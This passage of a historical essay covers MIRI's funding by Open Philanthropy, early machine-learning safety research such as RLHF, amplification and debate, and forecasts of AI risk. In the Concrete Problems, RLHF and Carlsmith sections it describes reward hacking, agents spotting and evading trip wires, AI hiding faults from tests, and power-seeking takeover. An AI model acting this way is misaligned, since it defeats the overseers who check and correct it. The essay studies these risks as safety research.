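MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable on the whole. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that *Inductive Coherence* was not compelling by itself. Its method respected the logical relations between statements, while the method in the paper on late results learned from patterns in past observations. The obvious ways of doing these two things conflicted, and MIRI arrived at logical induction by trying to do both. Soares answered the criticism about slowness by saying that he was not looking for a practical algorithm. The best existing ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all, so he counted any computable method as progress.

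Soares thought the main disagreement was about two other questions, which reading five papers could not settle. He thought it would be much harder than the advisers expected to align a very capable AI without understanding the principles of its reasoning. He also thought it would be easier than they expected for basic research to change which kind of AI people built first.

Before the reviews began, MIRI had shared with the funder parts of an email from Yudkowsky to Soares about MIRI's research. Yudkowsky wrote that when a MIRI result looked difficult, it usually meant the researchers were still flailing around. He expected the ideas that eventually went into a safe AI to be so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He may have been right, but his explanation gave outsiders no way to tell a deep result from a trivial one.

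### Larger grants, 2017 to 2020

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years and said it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main change was one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, was an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, and it had never found anyone else with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it was more confident than before that the research had some real chance of proving extremely valuable.

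That a single review could matter so much suggests a weakness in the 2016 exercise, which had included no outside review of logical induction. Its verdict on quality therefore rested largely on work that MIRI itself considered less important.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* reports a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, which, with the 2017 grant, brought the funder's support to about $2.6 million a year. In 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded a further $7,703,750, also over two years. A committee chose both amounts by combining its members' judgments, and both times the funder wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the money still due from the 2019 grant would bring in $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021. Good Ventures provided most of the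 new grant, $6,243,750. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo was going to provide the rest, but Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him and other funders took over his share.

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI rose almost ninefold, although its published opinion of the research had improved only modestly. MIRI kept most of its new results private for the second half of that period. Open Philanthropy was MIRI's largest funder, and it kept giving for several years without being persuaded that MIRI's research was worth much.

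### The end of the funding

The 2020 grant, which covered 2020 and 2021, appears to have been the last, and neither organisation seems to have explained publicly why no other followed. Judging by the timing, one reason may be that MIRI announced in December 2020 that its main research programme had largely failed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had also written that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. But MIRI may not have asked for another grant, so this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy turned it down.

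Some people sympathetic to MIRI later offered another explanation, that Open Philanthropy had become unwilling to fund anyone whose public statements might embarrass it or Moskovitz. They based this partly on conversations and partly on which groups had lost funding. It would better explain why MIRI received no grants after it turned to public advocacy than why the money ran out at the end of 2021.

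### Was the funder a good judge?

All four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which approached safety through ordinary machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had already shown interest in funding work on those problems. Amodei worked at OpenAI and Olah at Google Brain, Google's machine-learning laboratory. The advisers had reason to favour research like their own, and the funder shared their intuition that safety research should stay close to the most advanced AI work. But even Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI, was not convinced enough to change the review's outcome. The outside academics were mostly unimpressed too, but they assessed the quality of the mathematics, so their reviews did little to test the advisers' opinion that it was irrelevant to safety.

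In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, eight times as much as MIRI's renewal that year. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy hoped the partnership would let it influence how OpenAI handled safety. Critics thought it had given money and respectability to people trying to build the technology it feared. Years later, the interviewer in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* asked Karnofsky whether he regretted the decision.

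The comparison with a graduate student was also a poor measure of theoretical work, because it captures how hard a result was to obtain, and an easy result can still be important. The advisers' opinion about relevance depended instead on a forecast of how people would build advanced AI, and that forecast has held up well. Deep learning produced today's most capable systems, and MIRI's theorems played no part in building them. Soares would answer that this is what he was worried about, since people are building systems whose reasoning they do not understand.

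Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted MIRI's agent foundations research four years before MIRI admitted failure, but the programme that failed was a different one, a search for a replacement for gradient descent that MIRI began after the review and kept private. Open Philanthropy never published a review of that programme, and it was paying for more than half of MIRI's budget when MIRI abandoned the programme.

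## The machine-learning approach to alignment, 2016 to 2020

While Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were reviewing MIRI's mathematics in 2016, they were also working on a rival programme. They wanted to study safety in the kinds of neural network that other AI researchers already trained, and to test their ideas experimentally. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had doubted MIRI's approach for years. In a meeting transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky told MIRI's leaders that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about its bad strategy. He admitted that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

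### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described five problems that they thought researchers could start experimenting on immediately. All five concerned accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and the paper illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room (a side effect). If it earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it might close its eyes (reward hacking). Its owners cannot check everything it throws away, so it has to learn from very few checks to throw out sweet wrappers but not stray phones (scalable oversight). It should try out ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). If it learned to clean in a factory, it should not use the same harsh chemicals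 in an office (distributional shift).

Side effects, for example, are a harder problem than they first appear. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Penalising every change to the room would cover them all, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead penalise only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That excludes changes made by people, but doing nothing is not always safe, for instance when the robot is already carrying a heavy box.

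Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for being in a position to do damage, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An existing measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, called empowerment, captures how precise the control is, not how much it matters. A button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. A robot penalised for empowerment might also smash the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

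They suggested starting with a toy world in which an agent has to move a block past randomly placed vases that nobody has told it to avoid. DeepMind researchers soon built a set of similar small test worlds for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, the agent has to reach its destination without doing anything it cannot undo. Two standard learning algorithms became good at collecting the reward they could see but failed to avoid side effects, as the researchers expected, since neither algorithm had a way to deal with them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) lists several methods that other researchers had tried. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, used the five problems as its outline of AI safety. Setting the problems that others worked on had been one of MIRI's main sources of influence, and a paper from outside MIRI had now done this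 for a much larger group of researchers.

The wording of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" helped machine-learning researchers work on side effects without having to believe in an intelligence explosion. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions." Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable technical literature, and the paper suggested experiments for most of its problems. It mentioned MIRI briefly and politely, saying that MIRI had studied some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" without much application to modern machine learning. Soares and Fallenstein had used the circuit that turned itself into a radio to argue that testing could not establish safety. But Amodei and colleagues used it as an example of reward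 hacking, which they wanted people to reproduce and study in experiments.

A method that works on a cleaning robot might not work on a system that can deceive its makers. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues acknowledged this about one of their own suggestions, the trip wire, a deliberate loophole that alerts the designers if an agent exploits it. A capable enough agent might recognise the trap, avoid it and do harm in less obvious ways. Taylor (2016) and her colleagues at MIRI wrote their own machine-learning agenda that year, with eight research areas. They regarded any solution as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system never discovering some fact or never thinking of some strategy. Trip wires fail that test, as does another idea from *Concrete Problems*, which was to keep the agent from learning how its reward is calculated.

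### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors, had earlier written several papers on agent foundations. *What just happened?*, a critical history by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, treats his writings as the main arguments that changed the alignment community's outlook. In November 2016 he asked researchers to take seriously what he called prosaic AGI, meaning AI that can do what people do and is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that people would build it. If it was possible at all, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

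Christiano expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, which works best when success is easy to measure. He imagined an automated company that learns to maximise its profit. Its shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its computers and its reward signal. But as the technology improved, the company might learn to manipulate governments and become more powerful than its shareholders, and nobody knew how to train it to pursue their goals.

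One of the two groups Christiano was arguing against thought that useful work on alignment had to wait until researchers knew what powerful AI would look like. He answered that they might know already. A programmer in 2016 could write a learning program that might become superhuman with enough computing power, but nobody could write code for any of the proposed ways to align it. Researchers lacked a plausible method, and knowing more about future networks would not supply one.

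Others, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning such a system was probably infeasible and that people had to understand intelligence much more deeply first. Christiano replied that nobody could be confident it was infeasible, because that is a claim about every method anyone might invent. If it was infeasible, he wanted to know exactly why, since AI developers would probably need strong evidence before agreeing to hold back or build AI some other way. This is a good argument for trying prosaic alignment, even for someone who half agrees with MIRI, but it gives little reason to expect success.

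Christiano had separate reasons for optimism. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports his view that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a century or provably impossible, which made him think the safety problems were reasonably likely to be easy. He also set a lower standard for success. He thought MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence, whereas he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans had been in.

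*What just happened?* objects that Christiano presented a false choice, because a theory of intelligence might help people align neural networks even if engineers had built them without it. Christiano did expect agent foundations to help a little, but he thought that attacking the problem directly was far more promising and that hardly anyone had tried it.

### Learning from human preferences

The first widely used product of this approach was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is meant for tasks that people can recognise when they see them done well but cannot easily demonstrate or define. In the version that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed for games and simulated robots, training goes as follows:

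1. The agent acts, and the system saves short video clips of its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips and chooses the better one, calls them equal or says that they cannot be compared.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each moment a score, so that the clips people prefer have higher total scores.
4. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to act in ways that the reward model scores highly. Its new behaviour supplies new clips for people to compare.

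All of this happens at the same time, so the reward model keeps learning from what the agent currently does. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

If A and B have equal totals, the probability that the person picks A is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is about 73%. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win in a similar way. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. In the example, this penalty is about 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because even an easy comparison sometimes gets a careless answer.

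They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a built-in score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used afterwards to measure how well it had done. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents on the built-in score, and others on the choices of a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score.

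With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the real score in all the robotics tasks. Human answers were usually only slightly less useful than the program's. In one task they were much better, because the researchers had told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to help.

The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. Most agents learned a good deal, but in *Qbert* the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained the same way on the game's real score. An agent that moves at random seldom overtakes another car and so seldom earns points, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because each result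 with human feedback came from a single run, and one of the authors did the labelling for two of the robotics tasks.

The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no score existed, by supplying 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. Human supervision had become cheap enough to use with the reinforcement learning of the time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

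However, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model learned only part of what made play good. In *Pong*, a simple version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the ball going back and forth endlessly. *Concrete Problems* had described this kind of reward hacking. Continued feedback prevented it, but only because a person watching *Pong* can see what has gone wrong.

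### Supervising systems more capable than people

Comparing two designs for a power station takes more than a few seconds, and a very capable AI might produce designs that no human expert could judge. By 2018, alignment researchers were discussing several plans for supervising such systems.

Christiano's plan, iterated amplification, starts with a weak AI system that people have reason to trust. Many copies of it work together on a question that is too hard for one copy, dividing it into smaller questions and combining the answers. Because the group is slow and uses a lot of computation, developers train a single new system to give the answers the group would give. Copies of the new system then form the next group, and the process repeats. Christiano compared this to DeepMind's AlphaGo programs, which play the board game Go. A search through possible continuations finds better moves than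 the first guess of the program's neural network, and the network then learns to predict the search's results.

Geoffrey Irving, who also worked at OpenAI, proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge. A judge who could not find the error in a long technical argument might still recognise it when the opposing system points it out. The plan works only if honest arguments are easier to defend than dishonest ones when both sides argue well. Jan Leike and others at DeepMind proposed a related plan, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). AI assistants trained on human feedback would help people evaluate the next, more capable system.

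### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky replied to amplification at length in 2018. He did not think trustworthy parts necessarily make a trustworthy whole. He imagined helpers who each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening, and asked how any number of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. They might do it by passing notes according to rules none of them understood, but then the intelligence would be in the rules, and the helpers' good intentions would have no influence on what it was used for. On this view, which *What just happened?* broadly shares, amplification leaves the hard part of alignment in the arrangement of its components.

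Yudkowsky thought that a perfect imitation of a good person would avoid many of the usual dangers. But he expected that only an extremely powerful AI could produce one, and somebody would have to align that AI first. An imperfect imitation might contain something harmful that nobody had noticed. He compared the problem to checking a program that solves Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to show that it isn't also doing something else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send phone signals. He also expected gradient descent to produce networks with odd flaws that ordinary examples would not reveal. He thought these flaws would become dangerous once the system was powerful enough to come up with very unusual plans.

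He concluded that amplification could not produce an aligned superintelligence unless somebody already had one. He was still excited by Christiano's thinking and recommended giving him as much money as he could use.

Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real, but denied that he was relying on good parts to make a good whole. He thought systems became dangerous when something inside them was optimising for the wrong result, so he wanted to start with weak agents that did not do this, combine them without introducing it, and repeat. He did not need perfect imitation either. A copy could make plenty of mistakes, as long as they made it less competent and not hostile. The supervising group would always be a little more capable than the system it was training, and he hoped to let it inspect that system's internal workings. If somebody convinced him that this kind of oversight was impossible,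 or that nobody could train a system to be reliable enough, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

He also thought that MIRI's approach would run into most of the same problems, and that working on logic and decision theory postponed them. He thought the main disagreement was whether people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces, and he proposed testing this on simple tasks. Such an experiment could have made amplification look more or less promising, but could not have resolved Yudkowsky's worry about systems far more powerful than any that existed.

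In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, the MIRI researcher Hubinger (2020) compared amplification, debate, recursive reward modelling and eight other plans, all based on current machine learning. For each, he asked whether the training goal was the right one, whether the trained system would adopt it, whether developers could afford the training, and whether the result could compete with less safe systems. He thought earlier work had mostly concentrated on the first question at the expense of the second. Yudkowsky's doubts about gradient descent apply to the second question.

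### The first teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley

Much of this research came from companies that were trying to build advanced AI. OpenAI started in 2015 with the support of Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and its safety work grew the following year. Amodei ran its safety team. Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP.

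DeepMind had its own safety team, and the RLHF experiment was a joint project of the two companies. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had disputed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky in 2008, was a co-author. The members of these teams did not necessarily expect powerful AI soon. *What just happened?* describes a 2019 talk in which Leike told DeepMind's safety team that powerful AI might be about six years away. Apart from Legg, hardly anyone at the company seemed sympathetic.

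Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. He and his colleagues studied assistance games, in which a robot tries to give a person what she wants but has to work out what that is from what she does. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a robot that thinks a mother wants it to take her children to the park. When she barricades the door and screams at it not to, it revises its belief and stays at home. Similarly, a robot unsure of its goal may let a person switch it off, because her wish to do so suggests that it is making a mistake. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could be seen as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences.

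MIRI doubted that anybody knew how to build such a system for a superintelligence, or how to get it right even if they could. A robot that had learned everything it could from people would no longer have a reason to defer to them. If it had started with wrong assumptions about how people's actions reveal their wishes, it might then confidently pursue the wrong goal.

### From Atari to ChatGPT

After 2017, OpenAI's researchers applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models in a series of papers that led to InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. *What just happened?* cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used RLHF again in ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022, and the technique became a standard part of making commercial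 chatbots.

Christiano has argued that OpenAI could have achieved an effect similar to RLHF's by training ChatGPT on examples of good conversations. *What just happened?* disagrees and counts RLHF among the ways safety researchers sped up AI development. It also complains that the engineering work on RLHF quickly lost its connection to amplification and debate. Companies adopted RLHF, which works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but the plans for supervising systems whose answers people can't judge remained research projects.

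## Open Philanthropy's commissioned reports on AI risk, 2020 to 2023

By 2020 alignment researchers could choose among several technical programmes, but people who wanted to know how soon powerful AI might arrive, or how likely it was to end in disaster, had few sources besides Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Open Philanthropy needed its own answers because it was giving away large sums on the assumption that the danger was real. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, estimated that Open Philanthropy had $20 billion and probably most of the money in the field. Between 2020 and 2023 Open Philanthropy's staff published a series of long reports that broke both questions into parts, estimated each part numerically and showed the working, so readers could dispute the reports without having an opinion about Yudkowsky's Sequences.

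### The series and its reviewers

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher on Open Philanthropy's staff, estimated that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could more likely than not match the human brain, given the right software. The same year David Roodman fitted a model of economic growth to about 12,000 years of world output. Growth has sped up so much over that time that world output in his model becomes infinite around 2047. He saw this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the steady growth of recent decades suggests, not as a literal forecast.

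Tom Davidson wrote three of the reports. In one (2021), he concluded that AI that replaces human workers could plausibly push economic growth above 30% a year within the century. In another (2021), he estimated about an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, using almost no information about AI except how long and how hard people had tried to build it. In his 2023 report, he estimated the length of takeoff, which he defined as the time between AI being able to do 20% of the mental work that people are paid for and being able to do all of it. His best guess was about three years.

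Open Philanthropy sent Carlsmith's later report, on the risk of catastrophe, to reviewers with a questionnaire titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. It asked for rough probabilities because, according to its instructions, even rough numbers were better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". Reviewers' answers went to Carlsmith by default so that he could improve the next version. Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano all commented on earlier stages of the work.

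In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra posted a draft of her report on when powerful AI would arrive to LessWrong and asked for criticism. In the post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked readers not to share its graphs on social media, partly because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". More than a hundred later posts on LessWrong and a sister forum link to her post. Cotra, who worked for a funder, was now supplying the framework for one of the favourite arguments on a site Yudkowsky had founded.

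### Biological anchors

Cotra wanted to know when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, and then when anyone could pay for it.

Nobody had trained such a system, so she looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors. She gave each one a weight according to how plausible she found it:

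- **A human lifetime (5%).** A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ in all. Training the language model GPT-3 took about a third as many, so this anchor puts transformative AI very close even after Cotra's allowance for the inefficiency of machine learning.
- **A neural network about as powerful as a brain (65%).** Cotra split this into three versions, with different assumptions about how long the network has to work before it finds out how well it did.
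- **The genome (10%).** The network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes of information.
- **Evolution (10%).** Training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since they first appeared, which comes to more than 10⁴⁰ operations.

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were far too low, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

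For a brain-sized network, Cotra calculated the computation as

training computation = F × H × D

where F is the computation the network performs in one second of thinking, H is the number of seconds it thinks before it gets a useful signal about its performance, and D is the number of signals it needs. She called H the horizon length. A network that learns by guessing the next word finds out almost immediately whether it was right, whereas one that learns by carrying out research projects might wait months. Raising H from a second to a day multiplies the cost by 86,400. Her three versions assumed horizons of seconds or minutes, hours or days, and anything up to years. She took D from experiments on language models, which suggested that a network with N adjustable numbers needs an amount of data proportional to N to the power 0.8.

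Suppose that C is the computation that training would take with 2020 methods. Somebody can afford to train transformative AI in year y if

S(y) × P(y) × A(y) ≥ C

Here S is the most that anyone will spend on one training run, P is the number of operations a dollar buys, and A is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the computation needed since 2020. The anchors give a probability distribution for C. The probability of transformative AI by year y is the probability that C is no larger than the left-hand side.

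A C of 10³⁵ operations, for example, is roughly a trillion times what GPT-3 took. If the left-hand side grows 3.6-fold a year, it closes that gap in log(10¹²)/log(3.6), or about 22 years. Cotra's dates were later than this suggests because she did not expect spending to keep growing so quickly. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra had done the least research on how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her main source was a study of programs that classify photographs, which found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 program fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving about every two and a half years. She reasoned that researchers improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than they would on transformative AI, which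 nobody could yet measure directly. She also warned that many readers would want to change her estimate.

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI earlier, to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Most of the change came from a lower standard for what the first transformative system had to do, though AI had also progressed faster than she expected. She had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a scientist working remotely can do. She now thought automating AI research would be enough, since speeding up that research tenfold would turn ten years of further work into one. Such a system would not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, so she gave more weight to short horizons, which require much less compute for training.

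One of her adjustments moved the date later instead. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the ideal amount of training data grows in direct proportion to the size of the network, so a brain-sized network would need more data than she had assumed. A reader found it odd that a more efficient way to train language models should delay the date. It did so because her method set the network's size by comparison with the brain, whether or not an engineer would choose that size.

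### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in late 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, a long imaginary dialogue. It opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared computers with brains and forecast human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had made a more elaborate version of the same mistake.

Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation a brain performs is almost no guide to how much an AI needs, because the AI will not work in the same way. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. He argued that the computation an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand what they are doing. He expected new methods to arrive well before 2050 and disrupt any smooth trend. He thought people could predict that a technology would come eventually, but could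 almost never predict when until it was about two years away.

He kept this separate from his own view that Cotra's distribution put the date too late. He also complained that a huge, careful document full of alternative calculations would lead people to give its conclusion more authority than it deserved, however many warnings it contained.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) answered that most of the critique attacked assumptions Cotra had not made. She claimed only that people could probably build transformative AI with the methods of 2020 by a certain time if nothing better turned up, not that they would build it that way. Karnofsky stated his position in the title of a separate post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On that view, somebody with other reasons to expect AI soon would find nothing in her report to change their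 mind.

Yudkowsky had already answered this defence in his dialogue. He did not accept the estimate as a bound in either direction, because new methods could bring AI sooner, and ignorance of how to build it could push the computation needed above any of the biological anchors. He was right that the anchors guarantee no bound. But many educated people in 2020 assumed that human-level AI was at least a century away, and the report gave them a reason to reconsider that did not depend on an intelligence explosion.

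### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith examined what he regarded as the core argument for worrying about AI. He kept the idea of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals have reasons to seek power, but tried to do without several ideas associated with MIRI, including an AI that maximises a utility function, an extremely fast takeoff and a single AI that takes over the world. On his account, humanity could also lose control to many competing systems, just as chimpanzees have no power in a world that no single person or institution rules.

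The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
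|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
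| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the result the most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to make an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers only have to avoid trouble in the situations the system actually meets, and they control some of those. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many faults unless the system was actively hiding them. He pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the loss of all human power. People would have strong reasons to respond after the first serious accidents.

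He had limited confidence in the total. It ranged from about 1% with optimistic figures for the premises to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom already worried about it. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

### Soares's review

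In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but his own estimate was much higher. Carlsmith had included a shorter version of the argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He then made quick estimates for the six premises of the full argument and got about 69%, but he thought both results were too low.

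Soares expected developers to have very little time between building a dangerous system and somebody releasing one. He thought people could fail at alignment in that time even if it wasn't extraordinarily hard. He compared saying "maybe it won't be very hard to align these things" to saying "maybe my code won't have bugs". He expected the people in charge to behave more like the fumbling soldiers of *Catch-22* than the dutiful ones of *Saving Private Ryan*. If a system seemed to be drawing up plans to kill everyone, they might retrain it until the plans stopped showing up in their tests, and then go ahead. Carlsmith thought that discovering such plans would cause a much bigger panic. He also expected researchers to work with weaker systems for years and keep learning about the real problem during that time.

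They also disagreed about whether accidents would serve as warnings. Soares thought an AI's power would rise abruptly with the quality of its thinking, since someone who is 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine does not get 90% of the effect of having one. An AI capable of a trillion dollars of damage would therefore probably be capable of killing everyone, or soon would be, so there might never be a warning. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved gradually. Soares also expected people to waste any warning that did come. He thought they had wasted the coronavirus pandemic, which had not stopped laboratories from making viruses more dangerous for research. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the backlash against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as a counterexample.

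Soares also objected to multiplying the probabilities. He argued that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they tend to give each step something near 50%. With n steps, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two figures. MIRI's circle called this the multiple-stage fallacy. Their standard example came from the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate and put his chances at about 2%.

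The steps may also share a cause. If Trump gets through the first two stages, he is probably a better campaigner than Silver thought, so his chances at the remaining stages should rise a lot. Soares thought people seldom raise the later probabilities enough. He showed how the same method can make human survival look unlikely. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). The chance of survival is then only 22.5%.

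Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection in the report. He replied that some events do require several unlikely things to happen, so multiplying probabilities is sometimes right, as when estimating the chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning. Catastrophe requires at least that powerful AI arrives, that alignment is a serious problem and that people fail to solve it, and he thought three steps were too few to account for his low estimate. He doubted that survival required all three of Soares's conditions, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. But he granted that some of his premises might be more closely connected than he had allowed, and he was considering raising the probability that a trillion-dollar disaster would lead to a complete loss of control.

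### Separate premises or one model

Soares described a general picture of the world rather than offering a rival list of premises. In it, powerful thinking gives an AI a decisive advantage, an AI's goals go wrong unless somebody understands the AI very well, and institutions handle new dangers badly. He saw failure as the default and considered each of Carlsmith's premises likely for much the same reasons as the others.

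If Soares's picture is right, it explains the links between premises that Carlsmith's method tends to miss. But readers have to accept a lot at once to adopt it. One reader of the exchange found MIRI's account of why training would produce the wrong goals believable, but could not see how anyone could be more than 95% sure of it for systems that nobody yet knew how to build. He had hoped Soares would justify that confidence, and was disappointed that he did not.

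Carlsmith and Soares disagreed most about whether misaligned systems would go on to disempower humanity once people had started using them. In the three-premise version of the argument, Soares's probability for this was almost five times Carlsmith's. His probability that alignment is a serious obstacle was 2.7 times as high, and his probability that such AI arrives by 2070 was only 1.3 times as high. Much of the gap between Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5% and Soares's 77% therefore comes from different expectations about takeoff and about how governments and companies react to danger. MIRI's theorems and experiments on neural networks had done little to settle these questions.

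Carlsmith thought the gap came from many small doubts adding up, rather than from one decisive disagreement. On many questions where Soares was more than 90% sure of a bad answer, Carlsmith put some weight on a hopeful one. He suggested that the best candidate for a common cause behind all the premises was that "Eliezer is right about stuff".

### How the forecasts look in 2026

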